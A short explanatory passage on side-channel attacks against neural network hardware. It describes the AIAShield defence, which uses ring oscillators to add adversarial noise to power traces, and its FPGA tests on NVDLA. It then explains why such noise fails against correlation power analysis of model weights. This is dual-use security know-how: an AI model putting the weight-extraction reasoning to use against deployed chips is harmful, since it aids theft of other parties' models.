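Yan and colleagues designed their noise for a different attack, in which the attacker uses a neural network to infer another network's architecture from its power trace. Their defence, AIAShield, uses the idea of adversarial examples to calculate small changes to the trace that should make the attacker's network infer a wrong architecture, or even one that performs badly. Ring oscillators, which are loops of logic gates that switch continuously, produce these changes in the chip's supply voltage.

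The group tested AIAShield on an FPGA version of NVDLA and reports that it misled the attacker more than random noise did. It also worked against attack networks other than the one the defender used to calculate the noise.

This does not protect the weights from CPA. If the chip adds the same pattern to every inference, each point of the trace shifts by a constant, which leaves Pearson's coefficient unchanged. If the pattern varies independently of the inputs, it adds noise, and the attacker can compensate by collecting more traces.
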